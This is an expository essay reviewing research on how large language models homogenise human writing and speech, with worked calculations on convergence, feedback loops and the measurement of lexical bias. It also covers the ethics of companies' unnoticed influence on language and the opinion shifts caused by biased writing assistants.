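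None of these studies measures whether people's unaided writing or speech has become more alike. The podcast studies come closest to examining unaided language, but they track how common certain words are on average, not how much speakers differ. If many people pick up the same few words, their language converges somewhat, but this could be tiny compared with the differences that remain.

### Indian writers, American suggestions

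When the differences between two groups shrink, one group may account for most of the change. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 of them to see suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept with the Tab key.

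The suggestions cut writing time by about 35 per cent for the Indians and 30 per cent for the Americans. They also raised the average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A program for telling Indian from American writers was right 90.6 per cent of the time for unaided essays and 83.5 per cent for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 per cent. The researchers trained a separate program on the assisted essays, so this drop, unlike the one that Sourati and colleagues found, can't be due to unfamiliarity with AI text.

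The Indians seem to have moved further than the Americans. With suggestions, their essays came 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, while the Americans' essays came only 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. But both effects are small, and so is the difference between them. Agarwal and colleagues also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations, although the same 118 people wrote them all. There is therefore stronger evidence that the two groups' writing converged than that the Indians moved further.

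Corrected grammar does not explain the result, because the Indian writers' errors, as counted by a grammar checker, did not fall significantly. The vocabulary within individual Indian essays became more varied, rising to the American level, even as the two groups grew more alike.

The essays written with AI suggestions seem to have lost specific detail. One Indian writer who had no help described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any festival. One unaided writer gave a Malabar recipe for biryani with nutmeg and date chutney, while an assisted writer praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". These are hand-picked examples from different people, so they illustrate the finding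 but don't prove it.

The suggestions may sometimes have changed what people wrote about as well. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant named sushi as a favourite when writing alone, but three did with suggestions. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, yet the share of Indian participants who wrote about it hardly changed (3 of 24 without suggestions, 5 of 36 with them). The experiment didn't test whether any of these effects lasted, because nobody asked the participants to write again without the suggestions.

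### Whose English is the standard?

Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are deviations from it. It is a central topic in the study of World Englishes, the varieties of English spoken around the world. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that this belief influences chatbots at every stage of their development. Their training text overrepresents formal English from countries such as Britain and the United States. Developers test them largely on American English. The people who rate their responses, including those who speak other varieties, follow instructions on what counts as good English.

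A model can reproduce the preferences of the people who chose its text and wrote those instructions without holding any beliefs about English, though Ugwuanyi calls the models "ideological actors". One linguist asked ChatGPT to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English and got an exaggerated version that used a lot of Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language. Another found that ChatGPT often went back to American English after he had told it to use British English. Some models also give worse responses to users who write in other dialects.

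The same ideology appears in how people judge AI text. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that he had received an email containing "delve", which he called a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and used them long before chatbots existed. One pointed out that people who learn English mainly from books naturally use bookish words. Another said that foreign students already face teachers who suspect them of cheating just because they are clever.

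Alex Hern of *The Guardian* suggested that "delve" was common in Nigerian business English and had reached ChatGPT through African workers who helped to train it. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in Asian countries such as Malaysia and India, and less often in Nigeria and Ghana. This weakens Hern's theory, though news is not business English. Hern also called it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like AI. This makes more sense as sympathy for people whose ordinary writing others would mistake for a machine's than as disdain for African English, which is how Ugwuanyi reads it.

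If the word did come from outside Britain and America, ChatGPT spread it to American readers, and some of them objected, so convergence need not always be towards American English. The linguist Christian Mair describes a "standardisation paradox", in which English becomes both more uniform and more diverse. Models learn from social media posts and video transcripts in many kinds of English, and people in many countries rate their answers, so forms from one country could reach readers in another. But developers also reward models for using standard English. A Nigerian could come across more Indian expressions than before, while Nigerian and Indian job applications became harder to tell apart.

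So far, the evidence for uniformity is much stronger than the evidence for the other half of the paradox. Having Nigerian English in the training data does little for its speakers if the model produces a caricature of it when someone asks for that variety.

### What a shared standard is good for

A standard is useful even to people who did not grow up with it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, grant that too much variety makes it harder to communicate and work together, and that a standard can protect speakers of other dialects from bias. For example, an applicant in Lagos may get an interview because a chatbot made her letter sound the way a London employer expected. This helps her even if the employer's expectation was prejudiced, but it does nothing to reduce the prejudice. Employers who rarely see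 Nigerian English in good applications may even become more suspicious of it.

This is a strong argument for giving everyone access to standard English, but it justifies only part of the convergence. The applicant needs conventional grammar and perhaps a conventional greeting, but leaving the goddess out of an essay about Diwali doesn't make it easier to understand. The argument doesn't justify the change beyond grammar that Agarwal and colleagues found.

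### Who benefits from variety?

Variety can matter to speakers because the way they talk is part of who they are and where they belong. If an Indian writer describes Diwali as an outsider might, other Indians learn little about how she celebrates it. That may make sense if she is writing for foreigners, but if she just accepted an autocomplete suggestion because it was easy, she has given up some of her own voice for little benefit. However, the heavy users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues were satisfied with essays that sounded less like them, so some people don't mind this loss, or mind it less than the effort of writing.

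Variety also carries information, and whether losing it is harmful depends largely on who would use it. According to the 2026 review by Sourati and colleagues, people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may start to leave out small words such as "the" and "is", repeat themselves and misspell words. A chatbot that corrected their emails could hide these early signs from a doctor or relative. An earlier study by the same researchers also lists less effective targeted advertising as a possible downside of homogenisation. That would hurt advertisers, but many of the people they target would welcome it. Similarly, a job applicant may be better off if an employer can no longer guess her age from her letter.

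The same clue can therefore help a person when her doctor reads it and harm her when an insurer does. Research falls between these cases. Sociolinguists learn a lot from the differences between people, and everyone may benefit, but nobody is obliged to write distinctively for their sake. It would be a mistake to add all these uses together and call the total the value of variety to society.

Rewriting does not reliably protect privacy, either. The programs could still guess most characteristics better than chance, and their mistakes tended to put people in particular groups. A program might attribute the wrong politics to someone who wanted to conceal hers.

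Languages also draw on variety to change, which was Aitchison's practical reason for defending it. The review extends this argument to ideas. It quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that people could understand a subject only by hearing "persons of every variety of opinion", and cites work in which groups of people who reasoned differently solved problems better than groups of the most capable individuals. In experiments on creative tasks, people using ChatGPT had more ideas, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike.

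These findings are about opinions, reasoning and ideas. They apply to style only if people who write alike come to think alike, which is the weakest step in the argument. Sourati and colleagues' own rewriting experiment counts against this assumption, since they report that style converged while meaning stayed the same. A chatbot that supplies ideas as well as wording is more worrying, because people may adopt both.

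### Do different models keep people apart?

If people use different chatbots, competition between products might preserve some variety, such as the small difference between ChatGPT's "glucose" and Gemini's "blood sugar". But it probably adds less variety than the number of products suggests, because the models have a lot in common. Abdulhai and colleagues tested models from three companies, and all of them moved essays into a region of the researchers' map of meaning that no human essay had occupied. Models favour similar ideas even across languages, as Juzek found for words meaning "emphasise".

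A chatbot that adapts to each user could do more. In the mathematical model by Thejaswi and colleagues, developers keep updating each person's assistant, partly on her own writing and partly on everybody's. If ρ is the share of the update that comes from her own writing, two authors keep this fraction of their original difference:

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

Suppose each author moves halfway towards her assistant's style (λ = ½). With no personalisation, the authors keep half of their difference. They keep three quarters of it when two thirds of the update comes from their own writing, and all of it when the whole update does.

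### When models learn from AI-influenced text

Many researchers fear a feedback loop. A model favours common forms, people publish text that it wrote or edited, developers train the next model on that text, and the new model favours the common forms even more. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that rare words and expressions could disappear this way, within a language and across languages.

A simple calculation shows how the loop could make an expression rarer and how fresh human writing would limit the decline. Suppose each model uses a rare expression only 80 per cent as often as it occurs in its training text. If each model learned entirely from the output of the one before, the tenth would use the expression about 11 per cent as often as people originally did (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If half of the training text were always fresh writing by people who still used the expression at its original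 rate, the models' use of it would settle at about 67 per cent of that rate.

The loop therefore depends on what people do when they write for themselves. Thejaswi and colleagues analysed a version in which every author has a preferred style that never changes. If all authors conform to the same degree, retraining a shared model on their writing changes which style they move towards, but the differences between them remain as large as they would be with a model that is never retrained. This contradicts the common claim that retraining must keep reducing variety.

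The result would change if people's preferences followed their habits. If authors moved halfway to the model's style and then came to prefer the way they now wrote, each further round would halve their differences again, to a quarter of their original size, then an eighth, and so on. Adults with settled habits may be fairly safe from this, but students who learn to write from AI-assisted texts are more exposed because they have no earlier style to go back to.

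There is little direct evidence that the loop is already narrowing models' language. Gude and colleagues found that models from 2024 produced less varied news prose than models from 2023. But the older ones were base models and the newer ones had been instruction-tuned, which is a likelier cause than AI text in their training data. Later models used "delve" less even though it had become far more common in published text, which also counts against an automatic loop. Changes to the later stages of training can evidently outweigh what a model learns from the web.

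Developers could also interrupt the loop by rewarding unusual but good answers during those later stages, or by training models on several different good answers to the same request. In their review, Sourati and colleagues describe early attempts at both, but doubt whether the extra variety reflects how people really differ. Models asked to imitate a particular kind of person have often produced stereotypes.

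The most direct remedy is to keep training models on text that people wrote themselves. Text from before 2023 is safe but increasingly dated, so developers would have to pick out human writing from newer text. If they relied on detectors that look for predictable wording, they would tend to throw out writing by people still learning English, and the next model would have even less of their English to learn from.

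## Influence that speakers do not notice or choose

Suppose that every word people picked up from chatbots were clear, fair to everyone and no threat to variety. Some people would still object to how the words had spread. Their argument goes like this:

1. People adopt a chatbot's words without noticing.
2. They never agreed to this influence.
3. A few companies control the models it comes from.
4. It is wrong for a few companies to change how people speak without their knowledge or agreement.
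5. The change is therefore objectionable even if the words are harmless.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But people have always picked up words from one another without noticing or agreeing to it, so the argument depends on whether the influence of chatbots is morally different from other influences.

### Noticing and agreeing

There is good evidence that people don't notice the influence during a short conversation. In the picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues, only 3 per cent of participants noticed it. The influence also extended to their later judgements. When participants had to pick the better of two labels for a picture, they chose the chatbot's word 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

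People copy one another in the same automatic way, and they could hardly hold a conversation if they had to approve every word first. Not noticing an influence is a reason to complain mainly when noticing it would have made a difference. A woman who learns that she picked up the word "mug" from a chatbot probably won't mind, but she may well want to change back if she learns that she also picked up the habit of writing "reduces" where she used to write "may reduce".

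Consent raises a similar difficulty. Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to read its answers, and perhaps accepts that she may pick up some of its phrases, as someone who moves to Glasgow accepts that she may pick up some Scots. But someone who hears the same phrases on a podcast hasn't agreed to be influenced by a chatbot, and can't easily refuse that influence without knowing which phrases came from a chatbot.

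*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) uses the term "provenance laundering" for the way a model's phrase loses its origin when a speaker adopts it. Listeners treat the phrase as hers and trust it as much as they trust her, and she may have forgotten where she got it. Labelling AI-assisted documents can't fully solve the problem, because people keep using a phrase long after they have forgotten the document.

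Unnoticed influence from AI hardly matters for a word like "showcase", but it does matter for claims and ways of framing an issue, because listeners often judge whether to believe something by who said it.

### What is different about a chatbot?

The most obvious difference between chatbots and other influences on language is scale, since hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. Scale can make an existing wrong larger, but it doesn't make an influence wrong by itself. For example, millions of people have learned catchphrases from television without anyone wronging them.

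Having a **single source** matters more. When millions of people invent or borrow expressions independently, they change the language in many different directions. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that when people all choose from the suggestions of the same few models, their choices change it in the same direction. Dictionaries and schools have also had this effect, but they had identifiable editors and teachers people could complain to. A chatbot can have a similar effect without anyone setting a standard.

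According to Yakura and colleagues, GPT-3.5 dominated for about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, so the influence at first came mostly from one model. People now use models from several companies, which weakens this part of the argument, though those models share many preferences.

**Commercial control** can mean that a company steers the language, or only that it could. Nobody planned the spread of "delve", but Yakura and colleagues believe that OpenAI made later models avoid the word after it drew publicity. If so, a developer can make its models use a word less, and could presumably make them use one more. Advertisers and newspapers also try to influence how people talk, but they do it in public, where critics see the same words as everyone else. Chatbots talk to people one at a time, so patterns are harder to spot.

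Finally, users have little influence on a chatbot's language in return. When two people talk, each tends to adopt some of the other's vocabulary. A chatbot may echo a user's words during a conversation, but the underlying model doesn't change, so it favours the same words with the next user. Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, add that developers train models on writing and other stylised language but leave out most of what people say to each other. Words therefore pass from models into everyday speech much more easily than in the other direction.

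None of these features is new by itself. Films reach millions of people without conversing with them, and friends influence each other without noticing. A chatbot combines a broadcaster's reach with the kind of conversation in which people copy automatically. Yakura and colleagues also suggest that people's usual ways of deciding whom to copy, such as expertise and past accuracy, may work less well with a machine that discusses everything in the same articulate voice. This combination is a good reason to monitor chatbots' influence more closely than the spread of catchphrases, but it doesn't make that influence wrong.

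### A hub among 2,000 speakers

Yakura and colleagues use a simulation of 2,000 speakers to illustrate how much influence a central source, such as a chatbot, can have. Each speaker prefers one of two synonyms and has about six contacts, mostly close neighbours plus a few people further away. At the start, 10 per cent prefer the word that the chatbot favours.

The simulation repeatedly picks a random speaker, who copies the preference of a random contact. One time in 200, the speaker instead makes a fresh choice, with a 10 per cent chance of picking the chatbot's word. Without these fresh choices, everyone would eventually settle on the same word.

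After a while, the researchers add a hub that always uses the chatbot's word and connect it to between 0.5 and 10 per cent of the speakers, who can copy it like any other contact. In a comparison run, a single ordinary speaker also always uses the word but has only the usual six contacts. The hub raises use of the word much more than this speaker does, even among people who have no contact with the hub.

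A rough calculation shows where the hub's advantage comes from. Let *f* be the share of speakers connected to the hub, *x* the share who prefer its word, and ε the chance of a fresh choice, which is 1/200. A connected speaker has seven contacts, including the hub, and so copies the hub about one time in seven. If we ignore the fact that neighbours tend to share contacts, *x* stops changing when the hub's pull balances the pull of the fresh choices:

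(*f*/7)(1 − *x*) = ε(*x* − 0.1)

| Source | Long-run share using the word |
|---|---|
| Stubborn ordinary speaker (6 contacts) | about 18% |
| Hub connected to 0.5% of speakers (10 contacts) | about 21% |
| Hub connected to 2% (40 contacts) | about 43% |
| Hub connected to 10% (200 contacts) | about 77% |

A hub with ten contacts does little better than an ordinary speaker with six, so the advantage comes almost entirely from the number of contacts. Nothing in the simulation is specific to AI, so a newsreader who had 200 listeners and never varied her wording would have the same effect.

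The simulation shows that a source with enough reach can change the speech of people who have no direct contact with it, which supports the complaint that avoiding chatbots may not be enough to avoid their influence. But the simulation doesn't estimate how far English will change, because its result depends heavily on numbers that the researchers chose for illustration. If speakers made fresh choices ten times as often, the word would spread from the largest hub to about 30 per cent of people instead of 77.

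The simulated speakers also copy at random, so they can't dislike a word or drop it because it sounds like a machine. The hub's preference is fixed, whereas the preferences of OpenAI's models changed within a few years. Even a realistic simulation could only measure concentrated influence, not show that it was wrong.

### Chatbots and the language of values

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) uses discourse ethics, a theory developed by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to explain what could be wrong with influence that speakers do not notice or choose. On this theory, a moral or political norm is valid only if everybody could approve it as a participant in a real discussion. People in such a discussion implicitly claim that their statements are true, appropriate by shared norms, and sincere. Others can challenge any of these claims, and a participant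 who hears a good objection should reconsider.

Monti argues that a chatbot can't take part as an equal because it has no experience of the world to check its statements against, no standing as a fellow member of society, and no inner states to be sincere about. If a developer bans a word, for example, the chatbot can't dispute the ban and revise it. Monti therefore calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which can converse fluently without being answerable to the people they talk to. The argument mostly depends on the claim that a user can't change a chatbot's standards by arguing with it, which is weaker than the claim about inner states and less open to doubt.

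The philosopher Charles Taylor explains why this might matter for language. He holds that people can judge their own desires, which he calls **strong evaluation**. A man who wants revenge can ask whether that is honourable or petty, but to do so he needs words like "honourable" and "petty", which he learned from other people. If such words changed or disappeared, he would find it harder to work out what kind of person he wanted to be.

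Monti combines this with the idea of **value capture**, from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, which has three conditions:

- Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- An institution or some other setting presents an explicit version of a value, typically a simplified one.
- That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning.

For example, someone who wants to be healthy may buy a step counter and end up caring mainly about steps. In the linguistic version, a chatbot supplies the terms in which people think about what they want. A nurse might ask a chatbot whether she should leave her job. If it always discusses "burnout" and "boundaries" and never "duty" or "loyalty", she may come to see the decision only in those terms. Monti thinks this kind of capture needn't involve simplified values, since a chatbot can adapt its language to each user.

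The last step is **domination**, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere in another person's choices "on an arbitrary basis". Power is arbitrary in this sense when its holder doesn't have to follow the interests and ideas of the people it affects. A servant whose master could punish her at will is therefore dominated even if he never does. Monti argues that a company dominates the public if it filters certain political opinions or styles of expression out of a chatbot, because the people affected have no say.

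The step from influence to capture has a problem. Capture requires a particular version of a value to take over someone's thinking, but Monti describes chatbots' use of value words as erratic and dependent on context. A chatbot that talks to the nurse about boundaries on Monday and duty on Tuesday doesn't give her one version that could take over. Monti also treats erratic behaviour as adding something arbitrary to the conversation, but this confuses randomness with arbitrariness in Pettit's sense, which means unaccountable power. A filter could be perfectly consistent and still be arbitrary in that sense.

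A more serious objection is that the argument also seems to condemn churches, schools and novels, which give people words for their values, often without taking account of what those people think. Printers and schools were shaping language from above before chatbots existed, although Monti contrasts chatbots with a past in which language changed from the bottom up. Taylor himself says that language never fully dominates people "because we are constantly reshaping it". The nurse can reject the chatbot's terms, talk to a colleague or read a novel about duty, so influencing the words she thinks with does not by itself interfere with her choice.

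Monti could reply that the freedom to look elsewhere means little if most people rely on a few chatbots and a company can quietly change how they all talk about a disputed question. This reply is persuasive where a company really has that power and is not accountable for how it uses it. It also matters in practice because, as Monti notes, major political actors are competing to support models that reflect their own worldviews. But like Queloz and Bieber's argument about legitimacy, it applies to contested words and not to words like "delve".

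The account therefore supports only the premise that it is wrong for a few companies to have unaccountable power over how people discuss contested values, which is narrower than the premise the original argument needs. That power would be objectionable even before anyone used it, so we cannot tell from counts of AI-associated words whether this wrong exists.

### From words to beliefs

Anderson and colleagues call it "seep-in" when a word that didn't match a speaker's own preferences becomes part of her language through repeated exposure. They consider this fairly benign for words but worry that a model's political or social beliefs could spread the same way, which would be more serious, particularly if someone built the model with bad intentions.

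There is good evidence that AI writing assistants can change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards.

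*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

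Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions affected people of all political leanings and changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. This difference suggests that writing with the assistant has an effect beyond that of reading its points. The researchers attribute this to users partly writing the biased view themselves, since writing something can make people more inclined to believe it.

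In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people as they watched replays of their writing sessions, and by analysing records of 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever writers paused, typically for two seconds, and often before they had worked out what they thought. Writers therefore spent less time recalling their own ideas and more time deciding whether they agreed with the assistant's. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

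Topics that the assistant suggested often appeared in the final essays, even when the researchers excluded text that writers had accepted directly. This is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments provide, because the suggestions also depended on what people had already typed. Someone who had started writing about teenagers and sleep might have gone on to mental health without the suggestion.

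The researchers told all these assistants to take a side, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary chatbot changes its users' politics. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), text from ordinary GPT-4 shifted attitudes no more than a neutral text did, while text from models specially trained to persuade shifted them more than three times as far. The size of the effect depended on people's initial attitudes, which makes the averages harder to interpret, but it is reassuring that ordinary GPT-4 showed no sign of an effect.

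A smaller experiment, with only 83 participants, also shows why a comparison group is important. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 per cent of the people who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, but so did 31 per cent of those who talked to a balanced one. Discussing the topic may therefore have been enough to change some people's minds.

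### Is "delve" evidence of changing beliefs?

Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential ways of thinking could spread from chatbots the same way words do. The spread of "delve" is very weak evidence that they do, because a person can switch from "couch" to "sofa" without changing her mind about anything.

People also seem to pick up words through a different process from the one by which the writing assistants changed opinions. Repetition makes a word come to mind more easily, whereas the assistants supplied arguments that people wrote into their own posts. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed more than shorter ones did. It also notes that some attitudes, such as implicit biases, are hard to change for long.

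People's judgements can also change without any change in vocabulary, and a study of word counts would not detect this influence. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the trials where the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3 per cent of those where it matched.

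Liapis and Panagopoulos defend studying words as a tracer, which shows that language from models can enter people's own speech and stay there. They order the evidence by level, from words, through stock phrases and ways of framing an issue, to the concepts people reason with. Evidence about words is plentiful, but the evidence about framing comes from single-session experiments, and they know of none about concepts. This assessment seems fair, so the idea that beliefs also seep in from models is a reasonable hypothesis without much support so far.

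Words that carry a judgement would make a better test than "delve". People who call immigrants "illegal" often disagree about immigration policy with people who call the same immigrants "undocumented". If podcast guests began to adopt the term a chatbot uses, that would be some evidence that the chatbot had influenced how they framed the issue. But they might have changed terms only to avoid giving offence, so researchers would also need to ask about their opinions.

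### What people can do once they notice

Use of "delve" later fell, which Anderson and colleagues call "delve-pushback" and offer as anecdotal evidence that human choice still plays a role. Newer models also used the word less, but if even part of the decline came from people avoiding it, they were not simply absorbing whatever chatbots said. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest that avoiding known AI words can become a sign of competence.

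This control depends on somebody finding the pattern first. A speaker can't easily tell that she says "showcase" more often than she would have without chatbots. Publicity about "delve" let people avoid it, but most AI-associated words never get that much attention.

Influence on opinions seems to be harder to resist. Digital Watch reports that warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their views from shifting. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that people's beliefs about a model's country of origin made no difference to how much it persuaded them. Knowing something about the source may therefore offer little protection.

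The objection about process is therefore much stronger when a chatbot influences opinions than when it influences words. Someone who has heard about "delve" can notice herself saying it and choose "examine" instead. If a chatbot has changed her view of the death penalty, she has no particular word to notice, and she may have no reason to think the view isn't her own.

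## When a model's word choices count as bias

People who object to a chatbot's influence on their language often call it biased, which can be a description or an accusation. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much has a statistical bias, because its errors all go in one direction, but it treats nobody unfairly. An employer who rejects applicants because of their accents has a social bias. A model's vocabulary can have a statistical bias without a social one. A scale can be checked against a person's true weight, but there is no correct frequency for "delve", so anyone who measures a model's bias has to choose a reference first.

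### What a charge of bias has to explain

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. About a third gave no apparent moral reason for studying bias, and often discussed only how well the system performed. Researchers also used "racial bias" for different things. Some meant that a program scored sentences differently when they contained names associated with African Americans, which affects the people a text mentions. Others meant that a program for detecting offensive language rated tweets as more offensive when they were in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. That affects the people who write the tweets.

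Blodgett and colleagues argue that to call a system biased is already to judge some of its behaviour harmful. Researchers should therefore say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. The survey divides the harms into two kinds:

- **Allocational harm**: a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between groups.
- **Representational harm**: a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

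Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others measured stereotypes and assumed that they would lead to lost jobs. Blodgett and colleagues argue that a stereotype is harmful in itself, even if nobody loses a job because of it.

A reader tired of "delve" can say who suffers and how, but would struggle to say why the overuse is unfair, since the word irritates people of every group. Researchers can still call the overuse a bias, because statisticians use the term without blaming anyone, and the survey itself left out papers that used "bias" in other technical senses.

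### How to measure a departure

To compare the model's endings for news sentences with the journalists' own, Juzek uses a score called the log prevalence ratio. Juzek takes a 12-word stretch of each ending and counts how many of these stretches contain a given word, so that one repetitive ending can't inflate the result. If *c* of *N* endings contain the word, its smoothed rate is (*c* + ½) / (*N* + 1). The log prevalence ratio is the natural logarithm of the model's smoothed rate divided by the human one. Because *N* is the same for both, it cancels out:

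log prevalence ratio = ln[(*c*ₘ + ½) / (*c*ₕ + ½)]

Here *c*ₘ is the model's count and *c*ₕ is the journalists' count. Out of 100,000 endings, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 and the journalists used it in 16. The ratio is 5,180.5 / 16.5, or about 314, and its logarithm is about 5.75. A score of zero would mean equal use, and a negative score would mean the model used the word less than the journalists did.

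Adding 0.5 to each count makes it possible to score words that the journalists never used. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's endings and none of theirs, which gives a ratio of 843. If the journalists had used it once, the ratio would have been 281, so the exact scores at the top of the list don't mean much.

Another way to compare two rates is to subtract one from the other. "And" appeared in 9,214 more of the model's endings than of the journalists', the largest difference for any word. But journalists use "and" so often that the ratio is only about 1.3. The ratio better predicts which words will seem odd to readers, while the difference shows which words account for most of the change in the text.

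### The same model, biased and unbiased

Whether a model overuses a word depends on the text it is compared with. Suppose a model uses "delves" 14 times per million words. That is about 67 times the rate in PubMed abstracts from 2020 (0.21 per million), but slightly below the rate in abstracts from early 2024 (14.38 per million).

The real models that Juzek and Ward tested used "delves" more than this, but their results also depend heavily on the choice of reference. For each model, the table shows the word's frequency in the model's abstracts divided by its frequency in each of four bodies of text.

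| Reference | "Delves" per million words | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts, 2020 | 0.21 | 872 | 110 | 67 |
| Mostly news, since 2005 | 0.79 | 232 | 29 | 18 |
| Abstracts of preprints, since 1986 | 3.20 | 57 | 7 | 4 |
| PubMed abstracts, early 2024 | 14.38 | 13 | 1.6 | 0.97 |

For some words, the direction of the bias depends on which texts the model is compared with. ChatGPT-3.5 used "boasts" about 34 times as often as it appears in PubMed abstracts, but less than half as often as it appears in the news collection. "Surpasses" was four times as common in ChatGPT's abstracts as in PubMed, but only about a third as common as in the preprints. Saying that ChatGPT overuses "boasts" therefore means that it writes science a little too much like news.

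The choice of baseline sometimes hardly matters. When Juzek and Ward compared the two versions of Llama, 814 words were significantly more common in the output of the version with the later training. All but one of these words were also more common there than in the human originals.

### How a measured bias disappears

Once people adopt a model's habit, comparing the model with current usage no longer shows any bias. This has begun to happen, though only slightly, with "emphasize", whose rate in Juzek's English news collection rose from 17.9 per million words in 2020–2021 to 25.7 in 2023–2024. If the rate in the journalists' endings had risen by the same proportion, the model's ratio would have fallen from 314 to about 219, and its score from 5.75 to 5.39, without any change to the model.

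People don't even have to adopt the habit for the bias to shrink, because the newer reference may contain the model's own writing. Let *h* be people's unaided rate for a word, *m* the model's rate, and β the share of the reference text that the model wrote. The measured overuse is then

*m* / [(1 − β)*h* + β*m*]

which can never exceed 1/β. If ChatGPT-3.5 had written just under 8 per cent of the text in the 2024 abstracts, and people had written the rest exactly as in 2020, "delves" would have reached 14.38 per million without one person picking it up. If models wrote half of the reference text, no word could seem more than twice as common in their output as in the reference, however strange it would have looked a few years earlier.

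Once people have taken up a word that a model overuses, the model is no longer biased relative to its users, but it may have changed their language. A developer could in principle remove a model's bias this way, by changing the public instead of the model. To find out whether a model has influenced people, researchers need text from before its release, or an estimate of how people would have spoken without it, like the one Yakura and colleagues made for podcasts.

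### Which reference is the right one?

**Past usage** has the advantage of predating chatbot influence. But using it as the standard implies that people in 2020 wrote as they should, when the only thing special about that year is that ChatGPT did not yet exist. By this standard, a model that kept up with ordinary changes in English would look more biased every year, and so would a person who had started using words like "omicron".

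Judging a model against current usage fits the linguists' view that a community's habits determine what is correct. A model that matches current usage will also rarely sound odd. But choosing this standard means accepting whatever people do now, regardless of how they came to do it. That is a value judgement, and critics of chatbots dispute it.

Using **the user's own usage** as the standard gives priority to the writer's voice. This seems right when a writer asks a tool to fix only her commas, since even one changed word may then be too many. It works poorly for a learner who wants help changing how she writes.

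**A target community**, such as kidney specialists who read a certain journal, is a sensible standard when a text has to suit a particular audience. But somebody has to decide who belongs to the community. If its members look down on Nigerian English, a model that matches their usage perfectly will have no statistical bias by this standard but may still help exclude Nigerian English.

No reference is neutral, but some fit a purpose better than others. A historian of English should compare the model's word choices with past usage, while someone who designs an editing tool should usually start with the user's own writing. A claim of bias is incomplete without a named reference and a reason why the model should have matched it.

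### Words that models avoid

If a model uses some words more than people do, it must use others less, because the shares of all words add up to 100 per cent. In Juzek and Ward's figures, for example, "data" appeared 979 times per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts and 1,735 times in PubMed. "I" appeared 32 times per million and 215 times, respectively, although some of the human uses are probably Roman numerals, as in "phase I trial".

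Underuse gets less attention because readers notice an odd word more easily than a missing one. Measurements can miss it too. To keep rare words from distorting the list, Juzek gives a score of zero to any word that appears in fewer than 20 of the model's endings. If journalists used a word in 500 endings and the model used it in 10, its true score would be about −3.9, but the method would score it zero. The cutoff is reasonable in a search for overused words, but the resulting lists can't show which words a model leaves out.

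What a model leaves out may matter more than what it adds, because losing a "may" might make a paper inaccurate, while an extra "delve" would not. Whole varieties of a language can also go missing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews research on how this happens to African American English. Automated filters for quality and offensive language remove a disproportionate amount of it from training text, and it makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major collections. The programs that stand in for human raters during later training often score texts in African American English lower than other texts, which pushes models further towards mainstream English.

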